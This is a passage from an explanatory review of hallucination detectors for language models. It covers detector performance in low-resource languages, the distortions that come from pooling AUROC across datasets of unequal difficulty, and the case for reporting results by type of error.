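Models know less in languages that are rare in their training data, so they make more mistakes there. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors also get worse in these languages. They translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and also used exam questions that already existed in several languages. The table gives averages over four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

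| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, right answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Capitals, AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Official languages, right answers | 81% | 74% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Official languages, AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detector performance falls much less than accuracy does. For questions about official languages, this is clearly true of semantic entropy. For questions about capitals, it depends on how the drop is measured. From English to Urdu, accuracy fell by 66% and semantic entropy's AUROC by only 17%. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and semantic entropy's margin above 0.5 shrank from 0.21 to 0.09, a drop of 57%.

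One multilingual study clustered the samples by the similarity of their embeddings instead of by entailment. It counted an answer as right only if it contained the exact reference answer. This rule matched human judgment about 95% of the time in English but only about 88% in the other languages, mostly because one name can have several spellings. Varied spellings could also split right answers into separate clusters, which would raise their semantic entropy. The detector would then flag right answers that the grader had also marked wrong, which could make semantic entropy look better than it is in those languages.

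Probes trained on model activations did better than semantic entropy in every language, as long as their training data included that language. One type of probe scored 0.52 on capitals in Urdu after training on English alone, and 0.70 after training on Urdu.

### Pooling easy and hard questions

A single AUROC can also mislead when it covers datasets of very different difficulty. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. The models got 2.5% of answers wrong on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), 74% on Natural Questions and 93% on TruthfulQA.

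Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC over all 600 answers, 0.69, but simply scoring each answer by its dataset's error rate would have given 0.91. That rule gives every answer in a dataset the same score, so its AUROC within each dataset is 0.50. A detector can therefore have a high pooled AUROC because it gives higher scores to answers from harder datasets, even if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a dataset.

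Right answers tended to have higher semantic entropy than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the scores. This gave semantic entropy a pooled AUROC of 0.53. Without the reversal, it would have been 0.47.

| Dataset | Wrong answers out of 200 | AUROC as designed | AUROC after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | 186 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

For Natural Questions, the paper lists a score of 0.39 after reversal for one of the four models, Qwen2.5 3B.

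Cherif suggests that small models repeat common misconceptions when they are wrong but phrase right answers in varied ways. If so, this reversal should be strongest on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions about misconceptions. But semantic entropy worked slightly better there as designed than reversed. The apparent reversal on ARC-Challenge depends on five wrong answers, so it may just be chance.

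### Outside tests of the energy scores

Neither Semantic Energy nor spilled energy is among the 22 methods in PARALLAX, the 16 in OpenHalDet or the six in HalluScan. Staliūnaitė and colleagues independently tested Semantic Energy and found no consistent advantage over semantic entropy or answer probability. The results for spilled energy on nine benchmarks come from Minut and colleagues, who proposed the score.

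OpenHalDet would be convenient for a further test that compares each energy score with the log-probability of the same tokens, using the same answers and the same grader. Li and colleagues save the log-probability of each token, which does not reveal the level of the logits, but they also save activations from the model's layers. The output layer could turn the final activations back into raw logits, but the test would work only if the saved data include activations at every token, not just an average over the answer.

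### Reporting results by type of error

Even with perfect grading and a single dataset, one AUROC does not show which errors a detector catches. Suppose a third of a model's errors are self-consistent, and two detectors have these scores:

| | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Detector B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A and B look equally good on the older model. If two thirds of a newer model's errors are self-consistent, A's overall AUROC falls to 0.65 while B's stays at 0.80, and someone who chose A for the older model would have had no warning of the drop.

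A detector can look useless on average because it works in opposite directions on different errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a score based on variation between samples and found an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench and 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which average to about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They attribute the low TruthfulQA score to confident misconceptions, which vary little between samples.

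Researchers could report results by type of error on benchmarks that already sample several answers, without running the models again. They would separate the questions on which all samples agree from the rest, then count the right and wrong answers in each group. Semantic entropy is no better than guessing when all samples agree, so any AUROC above 0.5 on those questions shows what another detector adds. The wrong answers in that group are the errors semantic entropy cannot catch. Researchers would have to sort right answers the same way as wrong ones, which Tan and colleagues did not do in their test.

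The groups depend on the number of samples. A model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 will repeat it in all five samples 33% of the time, but in all ten only 11% of the time. Results from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same number of samples and the same temperature.

Splitting the errors by type also requires larger test sets. With 50 self-consistent errors and 200 right answers, a measured AUROC of 0.63 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.72. With 500 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.60 to 0.66.
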